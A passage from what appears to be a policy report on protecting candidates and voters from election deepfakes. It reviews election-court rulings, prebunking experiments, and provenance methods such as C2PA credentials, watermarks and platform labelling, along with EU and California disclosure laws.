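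Woolas asked the High Court to overturn the ruling. In December it decided that one of the three statements, about whether Watkins had kept a promise to live in the constituency, concerned his political position rather than his personal character. It let the judgment stand on the other two. Judges draw this line to leave ordinary political argument, including dishonest argument, to voters rather than the courts.

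Critics still objected that two judges had removed an MP whom more than 14,000 people had voted for. Although Watkins had won his case, the new Labour candidate, Debbie Abrahams, beat him by 3,558 votes at the by-election on 13 January 2011, 252 days after the original vote. Her win doesn't show that the leaflets had been harmless, because conditions had changed. Since May the Liberal Democrats had joined a government led by the Conservatives and angered many of their own supporters by voting to raise university fees.

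### Which rule would help a candidate hit by a deepfake

| | Romania, 2024 | Oldham East and Saddleworth, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for annulment | Breaches of election rules throughout the campaign | The winner's false statements about a rival's personal conduct |
| Who must be responsible | Nobody in particular | The winner or the winner's agent |
| Effect on the result | Asserted, without an estimate | No proof required |
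| From the vote to the ruling | 12 days | 183 days |
| From the vote to the new vote | 161 days | 252 days |

Under the British rule, Helen Marsh would have a good case if her rival's campaign had made the fake recording. A secret promise to a donor is probably a matter of personal conduct, and whoever made the recording knew it was false. She would not need to show that it lost her 400 votes. She could also have gone to court on the Saturday, because the same section allows a judge to forbid anyone to repeat a statement once there is reasonable initial evidence that it is false. An American judge would be very unlikely to grant such an order.

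If an anonymous account had made the recording, the British rule would hardly help her. She could try another section of the same Act, which voids an election when illegal practices on the winner's behalf were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. But she would again have to estimate how many people heard the recording and how many of them changed their vote, with no reliable way of measuring either.

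Romania's approach could cover fakes whose makers are unknown, but it would also create a new reason to make them. If a court can annul an election because of anonymous interference, a candidate who expects to lose, or a foreign government that wants chaos, can try to provoke an annulment by interfering clumsily in favour of the likely winner. The British rule is safer in this respect because a candidate keeps the seat unless the campaign itself was at fault. It also gives candidates a strong reason to keep their own staff honest, since losing the seat is a far harsher penalty than a fine paid out of campaign funds.

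## Does prebunking protect voters?

Courts mostly rule after the polls close, and corrections and labels miss most of the people who have seen a fake. Prebunking tries to reach voters before they see one. In surveys it works against false claims about election procedures, which tend to recur at every election. The results are less consistent outside surveys, and there is little evidence that prebunking protects a candidate from an invented scandal.

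### How inoculation is supposed to work

Much of the research builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. A vaccine trains the body on a weakened germ, and McGuire thought a weakened version of a misleading argument could similarly train people to resist the full one. The Communication Initiative describes a set of 90-second videos that follow the usual procedure. They warn viewers that someone may try to mislead them, refute the trick that person is likely to use, and then show a "microdose" of the trick in a humorous, made-up example.

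Suppose the local paper had tried prebunking a week before the fake recording of Helen Marsh came out. It could have warned readers to expect fake recordings of candidates, explained how easily software clones a voice and why fakers like to publish when there is no time to reply, and posted a clip of the outgoing mayor's cloned voice promising to replace the buses with donkeys. In theory, the warning makes people want to defend themselves, the explanation gives them arguments, and the example gives them practice.

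But researchers use the word "prebunking" for several measures. Some refute a specific claim in advance, for example by explaining why a dead person's name on the voter roll doesn't mean that anyone voted in that name. Others teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, such as fearmongering, in the hope that they will spot it in any claim. Brashier and colleagues did neither when they showed a bare "false" tag just before a headline.

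### Refuting election rumours before the vote

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested prebunking on 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the US presidential election. Participants either read short articles or talked to a chatbot, and the AI model GPT-4o wrote the text in both cases. For a randomly chosen treatment group, the material refuted two rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The control group got material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two genuine published articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

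Agreement started at about 4.7. After the articles, it rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.32, so prebunking more than cancelled the articles' effect. When 4,385 of the participants answered again between 11 and 15 November, after the election, the difference was 0.20 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.35). But prebunking barely changed the gap between the parties, because Republicans had started about 4.5 points above Democrats and both moved by about the same amount.

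Agreement with the rumours on the other topic, which the prebunking had not covered, fell even more, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. Part of the explanation may simply be that participants had not just read two articles promoting those other rumours.

Prebunking had a weaker effect on confidence in the election itself. Confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately rose by 0.16 points on a 0–10 scale, but after the election the gain was only 0.08, which could be due to chance. By then Donald Trump had won, and Republicans had become much more confident in the count for that reason alone. The chatbot did not clearly outperform the articles, which are cheaper. Only about a ninth of participants were assigned articles, though, so the study could have missed a small difference.

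Many participants had probably heard these rumours before, since Republicans already rated them at about 7 out of 10. For them, the "prebunking" was a correction that came before the next exposure. This makes the result more useful to election officials, who rarely get to speak to people who haven't already heard the rumours, but it weakens the case that early refutation has an advantage over later refutation.

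Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, compared prebunking with quoting a politician's allies to rebut his claims of fraud. Before the 2022 US midterms, some participants read how Republican judges and officials had rejected Trump's claims. Others read a warning about misinformation, followed by facts about how officials keep elections secure. In the control group, 71.8% said Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 76.1% of those who read about the Republicans and 75.4% of those who read the prebunking. Some of prebunking's effects on beliefs about fraud were still detectable in December.

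A parallel experiment ran in Brazil in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. In the control group, 56.6% were confident in the 2022 election. Prebunking raised that share to 63.4%, and statements mostly from Bolsonaro's allies raised it to 64.2%. Prebunking did better on most other measures.

Carey and colleagues then ran a third experiment to find out which part of the prebunking was effective. In January 2023, some Americans read the facts about election security with the warning and others read them without it. In the control group, 19.5% believed false statements about elections, compared with 12.3% of those who read the facts with the warning and 10.6% of those who read them without it. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%. Confidence in elections hardly changed, perhaps because about 87% of the control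 group were already confident.

The warning added nothing to confidence and seems to have weakened the effect on Republicans, which is a problem for inoculation theory, in which the warning is supposed to prepare people to resist. Brian Fogarty, a co-author, told the Lucy Institute that people who hear they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself". Carey and colleagues conclude that the new facts produced most of the effect. If they are right, prebunking should work best where officials know something that voters don't, and worst where nobody has facts to offer yet.

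### Outside the survey

Survey companies pay people to read researchers' messages, but voters can ignore them. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment from the 2024 campaign that Thad Kousser and colleagues analysed. A machine-learning model identified about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust election officials. From late September until just before the vote, a random half received videos, text messages, television spots, online ads and postcards about how officials enforce election law.

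Kousser and colleagues found no increase in turnout from the Houston campaign. They surveyed about 6,400 of the voters a month after it began and found no gain in general confidence and no fall in the belief that non-citizens often vote illegally. Trust in postal voting may have risen slightly. Linegar and colleagues had reduced belief in rumours on the same subject, but their material answered particular rumours and their participants had to open it. Carey and colleagues often found the largest gains among the people most inclined to believe in fraud, which suggests that the Houston campaign failed more because voters paid it little attention than because they could not be persuaded.

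Campaigns that raise trust in elections may also lower turnout. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms, using messages about how both parties oversee elections. Trust rose by 5 percentage points but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans, possibly because they felt less need to vote. The same effect among 200,000 voters would mean 2,800 fewer votes. That is more than the 1,000 votes moved by the fake in the earlier example of a million-voter election, although the lost votes would not all come from one side. The result needs repeating before anyone plans around it, because with 14,000 people a drop of 1.4 points is close to what chance can produce unless the analysis makes good use of past voting records.

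Teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique is easier to do on a large scale, because one video can serve for any election. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026) placed a 19-second ad about fearmongering in the Instagram feeds of 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The ad's weakened example was a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. One to ten days later, users saw another headline and chose between two answers about how it manipulated them. Of those who had watched at least half of the ad, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points.

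The size of that gap is doubtful. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow proper random assignment, and the researchers had to target 188,137 people in the control group to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 people in the treatment group. People who had watched the ad were therefore about four times as likely to respond, which suggests they were already more interested in the subject. An earlier YouTube trial that did assign people at random found gains of about 5 to 10% within a day. Even 59.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

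The Instagram result, taken at face value, allows a rough estimate of the ad's value to a candidate. Suppose a fake sways only people who would fail the quiz, a group the ad cut by about a third, from 61.8% to 40.5%. If a fifth of the fake's audience had seen the ad beforehand, the ad would save about 69 of every 1,000 votes the fake would otherwise move. The ad is also cheap. At $8.25 per thousand views, showing it once to a million voters would cost $8,250. But the vote estimate is generous, because a fake can also hurt a candidate among viewers who doubt it, as the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen did.

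Recognising a manipulation technique in a quiz is easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note that most of the good results for prebunking come from studies that ask people directly, and report much less benefit in a feed.

### Which fakes anyone can foresee

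Election officials can prepare for claims about procedure, such as those about slow counting, because they know the procedure and have heard most of the claims before. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* reports an experiment with nearly 10,000 Americans in which people trusted an election much less after learning that the count would take longer than expected. A video shown beforehand, explaining that the delay was normal, more than offset the loss of trust.

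Officials don't need a large budget for this. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, had the former head of elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, repeat a television interview about vote counting almost word for word in a studio advertisement. Both versions raised trust in the county's count by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. Neither had a clear effect on trust in elections in viewers' own states, so the benefit was largely limited to what the message covered.

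Scandals are much harder to prepare for, though sometimes the subject, if not the fake itself, is predictable:

| Fake | What people could have foreseen | A useful message beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden's voice tells people to wait until November | Lies about when to vote | Voting in the primary does not stop you voting in November |
| Catherine Connolly withdraws and the election is off | False news about whether the vote is going ahead | Check any such news with the Electoral Commission |
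| Michal Šimečka discusses buying votes | A late fake of some kind | Be wary of recordings that appear in the last two days |
| Helen Marsh promises to close the hospital | An attack on her record | Marsh explains her vote on the hospital's budget |

The messages about Biden and Connolly give voters a usable fact, or at least a place to find it. The one about Šimečka is only a warning, which was the part of the prebunking that added little in Carey and colleagues' experiment. The warning might even have made Slovaks doubt a genuine recording.

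Marsh is in a better position than Šimečka because her opponents could find her old vote to trim the hospital's budget as easily as Peter did. If she had explained that vote in September and promised to keep the hospital open, Peter might have been less annoyed when he looked it up. This is ordinary campaigning and would also help against a truthful attack. But if no fake ever appeared, she would have reminded voters of the decision she least wants to discuss. She also couldn't prepare this way for an invented affair or bribe, because she would have no record to explain.

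### Training people to recognise deepfakes

When researchers can't predict what a deepfake will contain, they have mostly tried to teach people what deepfakes look like or how they work. Such inoculation can be passive, which usually means reading or watching something, or active, which means taking part in something, such as a game. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, gave participants passive, active or no inoculation, then showed them a political deepfake that either agreed or conflicted with their views. Inoculated participants found the deepfake less credible, were more aware of deepfakes and were more willing to debunk them.

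But deepfakes that conflicted with participants' views led to greater agreement with the disinformation. This matters for a candidate because a deepfake attacking her conflicts with her supporters' views, and Hameleers's team also found the most damage among supporters. The parallel is loose because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a message about an issue, and a voter can reject a message but still dislike the person who seems to deliver it.

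Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, ran a two-wave experiment with US participants. They compared a warning about deepfakes, tips on identifying them, and both together, each as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection and made people feel more capable. A week later, detection was still good in every condition, though some groups felt less sure of their abilities. This does not show that the tips' advantage lasted, because people who saw only the warning may have caught up.

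Tips for spotting deepfakes may be less useful when the fakes are good. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) showed 1,361 people in Switzerland ten-second clips, some of them high-quality deepfakes, and found that participants struggled to identify the fakes by their visual features (*The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*). Advice to look for odd hands or blurred teeth goes out of date as the software improves, and it doesn't help people recognize cloned voices.

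Valenzuela and Herasimenka summarise a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, in which information given beforehand lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But credibility is the wrong measure of harm to a candidate if viewers hold a clip against her even when they know it is fake, as many did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

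The missing experiment is simple. Researchers would inoculate some participants a week before showing them a fake scandal, show others the scandal without inoculation, and show a third group no scandal. They would then ask all three groups what they think of the candidate and how they would vote. Groups of about 700, as in the fact-check experiment proposed earlier, would be large enough for the question about opinions but not for the one about votes.

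### How long protection lasts

Estimates of how long prebunking works range from less than a week to five months, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections* reports a 2024 experiment by Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues in which an official video about election security raised trust, even when a video of Trump alleging fraud followed it. A week later, neither this effect nor the harm from Trump's video on its own remained. The effect on rumour beliefs that Linegar and colleagues measured lasted longer, with about 60% of it remaining after the election. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting gains among Republicans. The five-month result, from Instagram, comes from a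 fresh sample in which far fewer people responded from the treatment group than from the control group, so those who did may have been the most interested.

Protection seems to fade mainly because people forget what they learned. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments with 11,759 Americans that tested a text, a game and a video, and whether "booster" messages make their effects last longer. Van der Linden and colleagues add that short lessons about a single technique tend to protect people for longer than broad ones, probably because they are easier to remember.

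It would therefore make sense to send the prebunking message shortly before postal ballots go out and again before polling day. Officials can plan this for claims about voting procedure, since they set the election calendar. Everyone else has to guess when to send a warning, because whoever makes the fake chooses when to release it.

### Doubting real footage

A lesson about manipulation can make people doubt true stories that use the same technique. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who worked on a Cornell-led study of nearly 7,300 people reported by ScienceBlog, says that people who learn to watch for emotional language will disbelieve true items containing it as much as false ones. Van der Linden and colleagues, however, cite a pooled analysis in which inoculation made people better at spotting manipulation without making them unduly sceptical of credible content. Both can be right, because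 a headline can be manipulative and true. A genuine recording of Marsh taking a bribe, for example, would justifiably make people angry.

The Instagram trial can't show whether people learned to tell manipulative headlines from honest ones, because its quiz contained one made-up headline and no honest one for comparison. Someone who had learned to call everything manipulative would have scored full marks. Pennycook and colleagues had better results when they combined inoculation with a reminder to think about accuracy, which improved people's judgement of what was true as well as what was manipulative.

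The evidence on deepfakes is limited but fairly encouraging. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, tested five kinds of training with AI-generated images. Text and visual training helped people tell fakes from real pictures without lowering their trust in the real ones, although the gains did not fully last. Another version of their paper, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), notes that earlier literacy tips had made people more sceptical of authentic images as well.

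Training that works on neutral images may work less well on politicians, whom people already judge by party. In the experiments by Barari and colleagues, according to Washington University in St. Louis, 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats recognised that a clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 was real. Teaching people how convincing fakes can be might give the other 42% of Democrats another reason to reject the clip. Generic warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment also made viewers less willing to rely on a genuine confession, so telling voters only that deepfakes exist is probably the worst form of prebunking. Giving them a specific fact, such as the date of the vote or where to check whether a candidate has withdrawn, carries much less of this risk because it gives them no reason to doubt anything true.

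## Can provenance limit the damage?

Prebunking works only if voters remember it when they see a fake. Provenance puts the information in the file, where a platform's software can read it during upload. If every AI tool marked its output and every platform checked for the marks, viewers could see a label from the first minute. But platforms miss many marked files, and anyone trying to deceive voters can use a tool that adds no marks. Credentials on genuine footage have better prospects, but they solve a different problem from Helen Marsh's.

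### How a signed credential works

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021 (The Washington Post, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). It is a voluntary industry standard, not a government or international one (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026).

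Suppose a local broadcaster films a speech by Marsh with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera records facts about the video, such as the device and the time. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls these statements assertions.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the file.
3. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
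4. When an editor trims the video, the editing program adds a record of the change, calculates a new hash and signs again.
5. When the broadcaster uploads the video, the platform checks that it contains a signed record, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that the hash still matches the file. It can then show the record to viewers.

AI generators can use the same procedure to label a file as AI-made. When The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, the video's credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

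The signature reveals any tampering with the record, but it can't stop someone from deleting the whole record, and the video still plays without it. A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is true. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A camera pointed at a screen would correctly certify that it had filmed something, even if the screen was showing a deepfake.

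### Invisible watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of changes to pixels or audio that are too slight for people to notice but that a decoder can detect. Because the pattern is in the content itself, it can survive when someone deletes the metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file. But a watermark usually holds little more than a reference number, and decoders can make mistakes.

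A fingerprint requires no change to the file. A platform calculates a code from the content and compares it with a database of codes from known items. Unlike the hash in a credential, this code stays almost the same after small edits.

| Method | Where the information is | After someone deletes the metadata | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | In metadata attached to the file | Lost | A camera, editing program or AI tool that signs |
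| Invisible watermark | In the pixels or sound | Usually still readable | A tool that adds the watermark |
| Fingerprint | In a separate database | Unaffected | A known copy of the item in the database |

A watermark can also hold a reference number for finding a stored copy of the signed credential. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin, and all 20 relied on a signed credential that matched the file, whether it was still attached or recovered through the watermark.

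Beginners can remove visible marks, and Young and colleagues expect that skilled attackers can defeat all three methods. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

### From the generator to the voter

Suppose someone makes a deepfake video of a candidate promising to close a hospital. A voter will see a label based on provenance only if the tool used to make the video marks it, the mark survives, and the platform reads the mark and puts a label where the voter will look.

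Most well-known generators now mark their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. But someone running a freely available model on their own computer can leave out the marks. Misleading media can also be made without AI, by hiring an impersonator or by slowing down real footage, as in the Pelosi video.

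The marks can also disappear before the upload. A screen recording is a new file, so it lacks the original's credentials. A watermark may survive because the recording copies the picture, but a poor copy can make it unreadable.

Platforms delete many of the provenance signals that remain. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files and then downloaded them, most of the signals were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. A fact-checker with those tools could therefore still identify some fakes that viewers had no way of recognising.

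Platforms also look for different signals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they rely on signals that tools add when they make the content. But *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news media standards body IPTC, found in March 2026 that Instagram apparently read IPTC metadata but not C2PA metadata, while LinkedIn read C2PA but not IPTC. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's simpler C2PA records and not Google's.

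Joining the standards body doesn't guarantee that a platform will read the credentials. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). In September, TikTok still failed to label the two OpenAI files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, although both had C2PA credentials.

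Sometimes there is nowhere to put a label, as with the fake Biden phone call to New Hampshire voters. 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that television broadcasters in Japan cannot carry credentials in their signal. The Slovak fake was an audio recording, and of the four platforms Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, only YouTube has a specific notice for synthetic sound.

### What platforms label

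Several groups have tested platforms by uploading AI-made files to see whether a label appeared. The Washington Post posted a Sora video on eight platforms in October 2025. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to read. The news outlet Indicator ran a larger test that month, described in *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

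| Test | Uploads | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 61% |

Labelling rates are rising, but the testers used different tools and platforms, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. X labelled the fewest files in the September test, 7 of 17.

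These conditions favor the platforms, because the testers left the marks in place and uploaded the files directly. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts from searches on risky subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few items, the true rate could be from about a fifth to nearly a half. They used the EU's broad definition, so the 43 include invented people and events as well as real politicians. Across the whole sample, the median deepfake had 160,000 views.

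The labeling rate may be even lower for misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports visible labels on 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it found.

A label helps more if it is there from the start. In the earlier example of a fake that moves 1,000 votes, a late label saved 126 of them, because only 40% of viewers saw the video after it was labeled. A label added at upload would reach every viewer and, on the same assumptions, save 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 315 votes. If platforms label only a third of such fakes, the average saving falls to about 104 votes. Even this estimate is generous, because the 63% comes from a prominent warning that a video was a deepfake, and a small "AI-generated" notice probably does less.

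### Whether viewers notice and understand it

Many labels are easy to miss. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' larger collection of posts, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study with sighted and blind participants, found that people sometimes overlooked descriptions because they were concentrating on the content. Sighted participants found visible watermarks among the easiest signs to understand, but a watermark in the picture is little use to someone who relies on a screen reader. Some watermarks are also tiny, such as the ghost icon that Snapchat puts on images from its AI, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

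People who do notice a label may trust it too much. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, participants looked at faces for four seconds, some with a wrong label about whether AI had made them. Participants could not reliably reject the wrong labels because they could not tell from the face itself whether it was AI-made. The paper suggests that this may matter more in feeds, where people spend less time on each item. Credentials on real footage raise a similar problem. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), viewers may take a credible record as proof that the content is true.

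More detailed provenance records may help people who are willing to read them. *Unspectacular Feed* tested a system that showed viewers the source images, the prompt, the image's purpose and the parts that AI had generated. Its 15 viewers used these records to judge whether posts about armed conflict were trustworthy, and they became more aware that AI may have altered only part of an image. But they were in a study about the records, and someone scrolling through a feed the evening before an election is much less likely to open one.

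None of these studies measured opinions of a candidate or votes.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, and people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. An amendment that took effect days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the marking duty until 2 December for generators already on the market, but not the duty to disclose deepfakes (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The grace period has now ended, and a company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

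Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test during the grace period, so more tools may mark their files now. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying with Article 50 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)).

The Act leaves two gaps that matter in elections. It exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a campaign has to disclose a deepfake of Marsh, but a private citizen who makes one may not have to. Its marking duties also apply to the makers of AI tools and don't require platforms to read the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections. It mentions prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, and the Commission's election guidelines recommend them, but platforms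 can choose other measures.

California's AI Transparency Act will eventually cover the platforms too. It was due to start in January 2026, but a law signed in October 2025 delayed it to 2 August, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The Act applies to AI services with more than a million monthly users that people can use in California, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting their own output. Someone making a fake can decline the visible disclosure. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but a candidate can't sue under the Act.

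From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to check the files they distribute for provenance data, keep that data where technically feasible, and show users any information it contains about AI use. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders sold in the state will have to let users add provenance data to what they capture. The platform duties would close the gap found in the upload tests, but they start two months after the 2026 midterms. Platforms might also challenge them under Section 230, the federal law used to strike down California's 72-hour takedown rule.

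### Marking fakes

Provenance marks could save time before anyone reports a fake, which is when takedowns lose the most time. They would be most useful under a rule like Brazil's 72-hour ban on new AI-made content, because platforms could use them to identify AI-made videos and may also be able to read the date from them. Elsewhere, someone still has to judge whether a video is deceptive or satirical. A label also doesn't necessarily slow a video's spread. YouTube doesn't reduce recommendations for videos with an AI label, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

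Provenance marks may help fact-checkers sooner than viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that neither Google nor OpenAI let the public use its watermark detector. By September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could check files with free tools from both companies. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Google's Gemini recognised every image from Google's own generator after the testers had removed the visible watermark. A positive result can identify a fake within minutes, far sooner than a typical fact-check. A negative result is weak evidence that a file is authentic, because the maker may have used another company's tool or one that adds no marks.

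This weakness is worst for the most harmful fakes. A campaign that pays for an AI attack ad has little reason to hide the tool, so marks could reveal the use of AI in the many midterm ads that had no disclaimer. But someone who anonymously releases a fake recording two days before a vote has a strong reason to avoid tools that add marks. Platforms can also use software that looks for signs of AI in the content, as YouTube has done since May 2026. Because this software makes mistakes, YouTube lets uploaders remove the labels it adds, and dishonest uploaders can remove them too. An unlabeled fake may even look more credible if other fakes carry labels.

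Fingerprints work without the maker's cooperation. Once a moderator has judged one copy of a fake, the platform can search for others, even if the fake was made without AI. If platforms shared the fingerprint, they could also find copies on each other's services. In the earlier example, where the fake was taken down on Facebook but copies stayed up on X, sharing the fingerprint would have roughly doubled the votes saved. Young and colleagues recommend that people review the matches, because different files can have similar fingerprints.

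Marks can also discredit real footage. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, so that the tool correctly records that AI was used. A platform that shows only a short AI label would make the real event look invented. To prevent this, they recommend showing viewers where the edit is and what the original looked like.

### Proving that footage is real

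Credentials work better when the file's creator wants people to be able to check it. Suppose Marsh's rival claims that a video of her crowded rally is AI-generated. If a news photographer filmed it with a signing camera, the credentials can show which device recorded it and that nobody has altered it since. The rival would have to argue that the photographer staged the crowd or that the signature was fraudulent. This could limit the liar's dividend, though nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could do so by repeating the German experiment about politicians who falsely dismissed a genuine video as a deepfake, and showing some participants a valid credential.

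Interest is moving toward provenance. 小寺 describes C2PA's role as shifting from spotting fakes to proving that footage is real, partly because of the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster. The British government began a trial of credentials on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Several recent cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone can sign what they record. But Young and colleagues warn that signatures from ordinary offline devices don't allow high confidence, because someone could misuse the signing key unless special hardware protects it.

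Proving that an event never happened is much harder. A missing credential is evidence of a fake only if genuine recordings of that kind usually have one. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and no fake has a valid credential from a camera. If a share s of real clips have credentials, then

chance that a clip without credentials is fake = 1 ÷ (2 − s)

At s = 5%, the chance is 51%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the missing credential. At s = 90%, it is 91%, which would be useful but would also cast suspicion on genuine clips from witnesses with old phones and campaigns that can't afford the equipment.

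For an official source, s could be close to 100%. If RTÉ had signed all its bulletins and Facebook had shown the signatures, viewers of the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly could have noticed that it had none. They would have needed to know that RTÉ signed its bulletins, and genuine clips would have needed to keep their credentials when other people copied them.

For secret recordings, s is close to zero. People who record a politician in private rarely use signing equipment, and they may not want a file that could help identify them. The missing credential on Marsh's fake recording is therefore no evidence in her favour. Even if she signed every speech she gives, she would have no proof of what she said to the donor unless she had also made a signed recording of the whole conversation.
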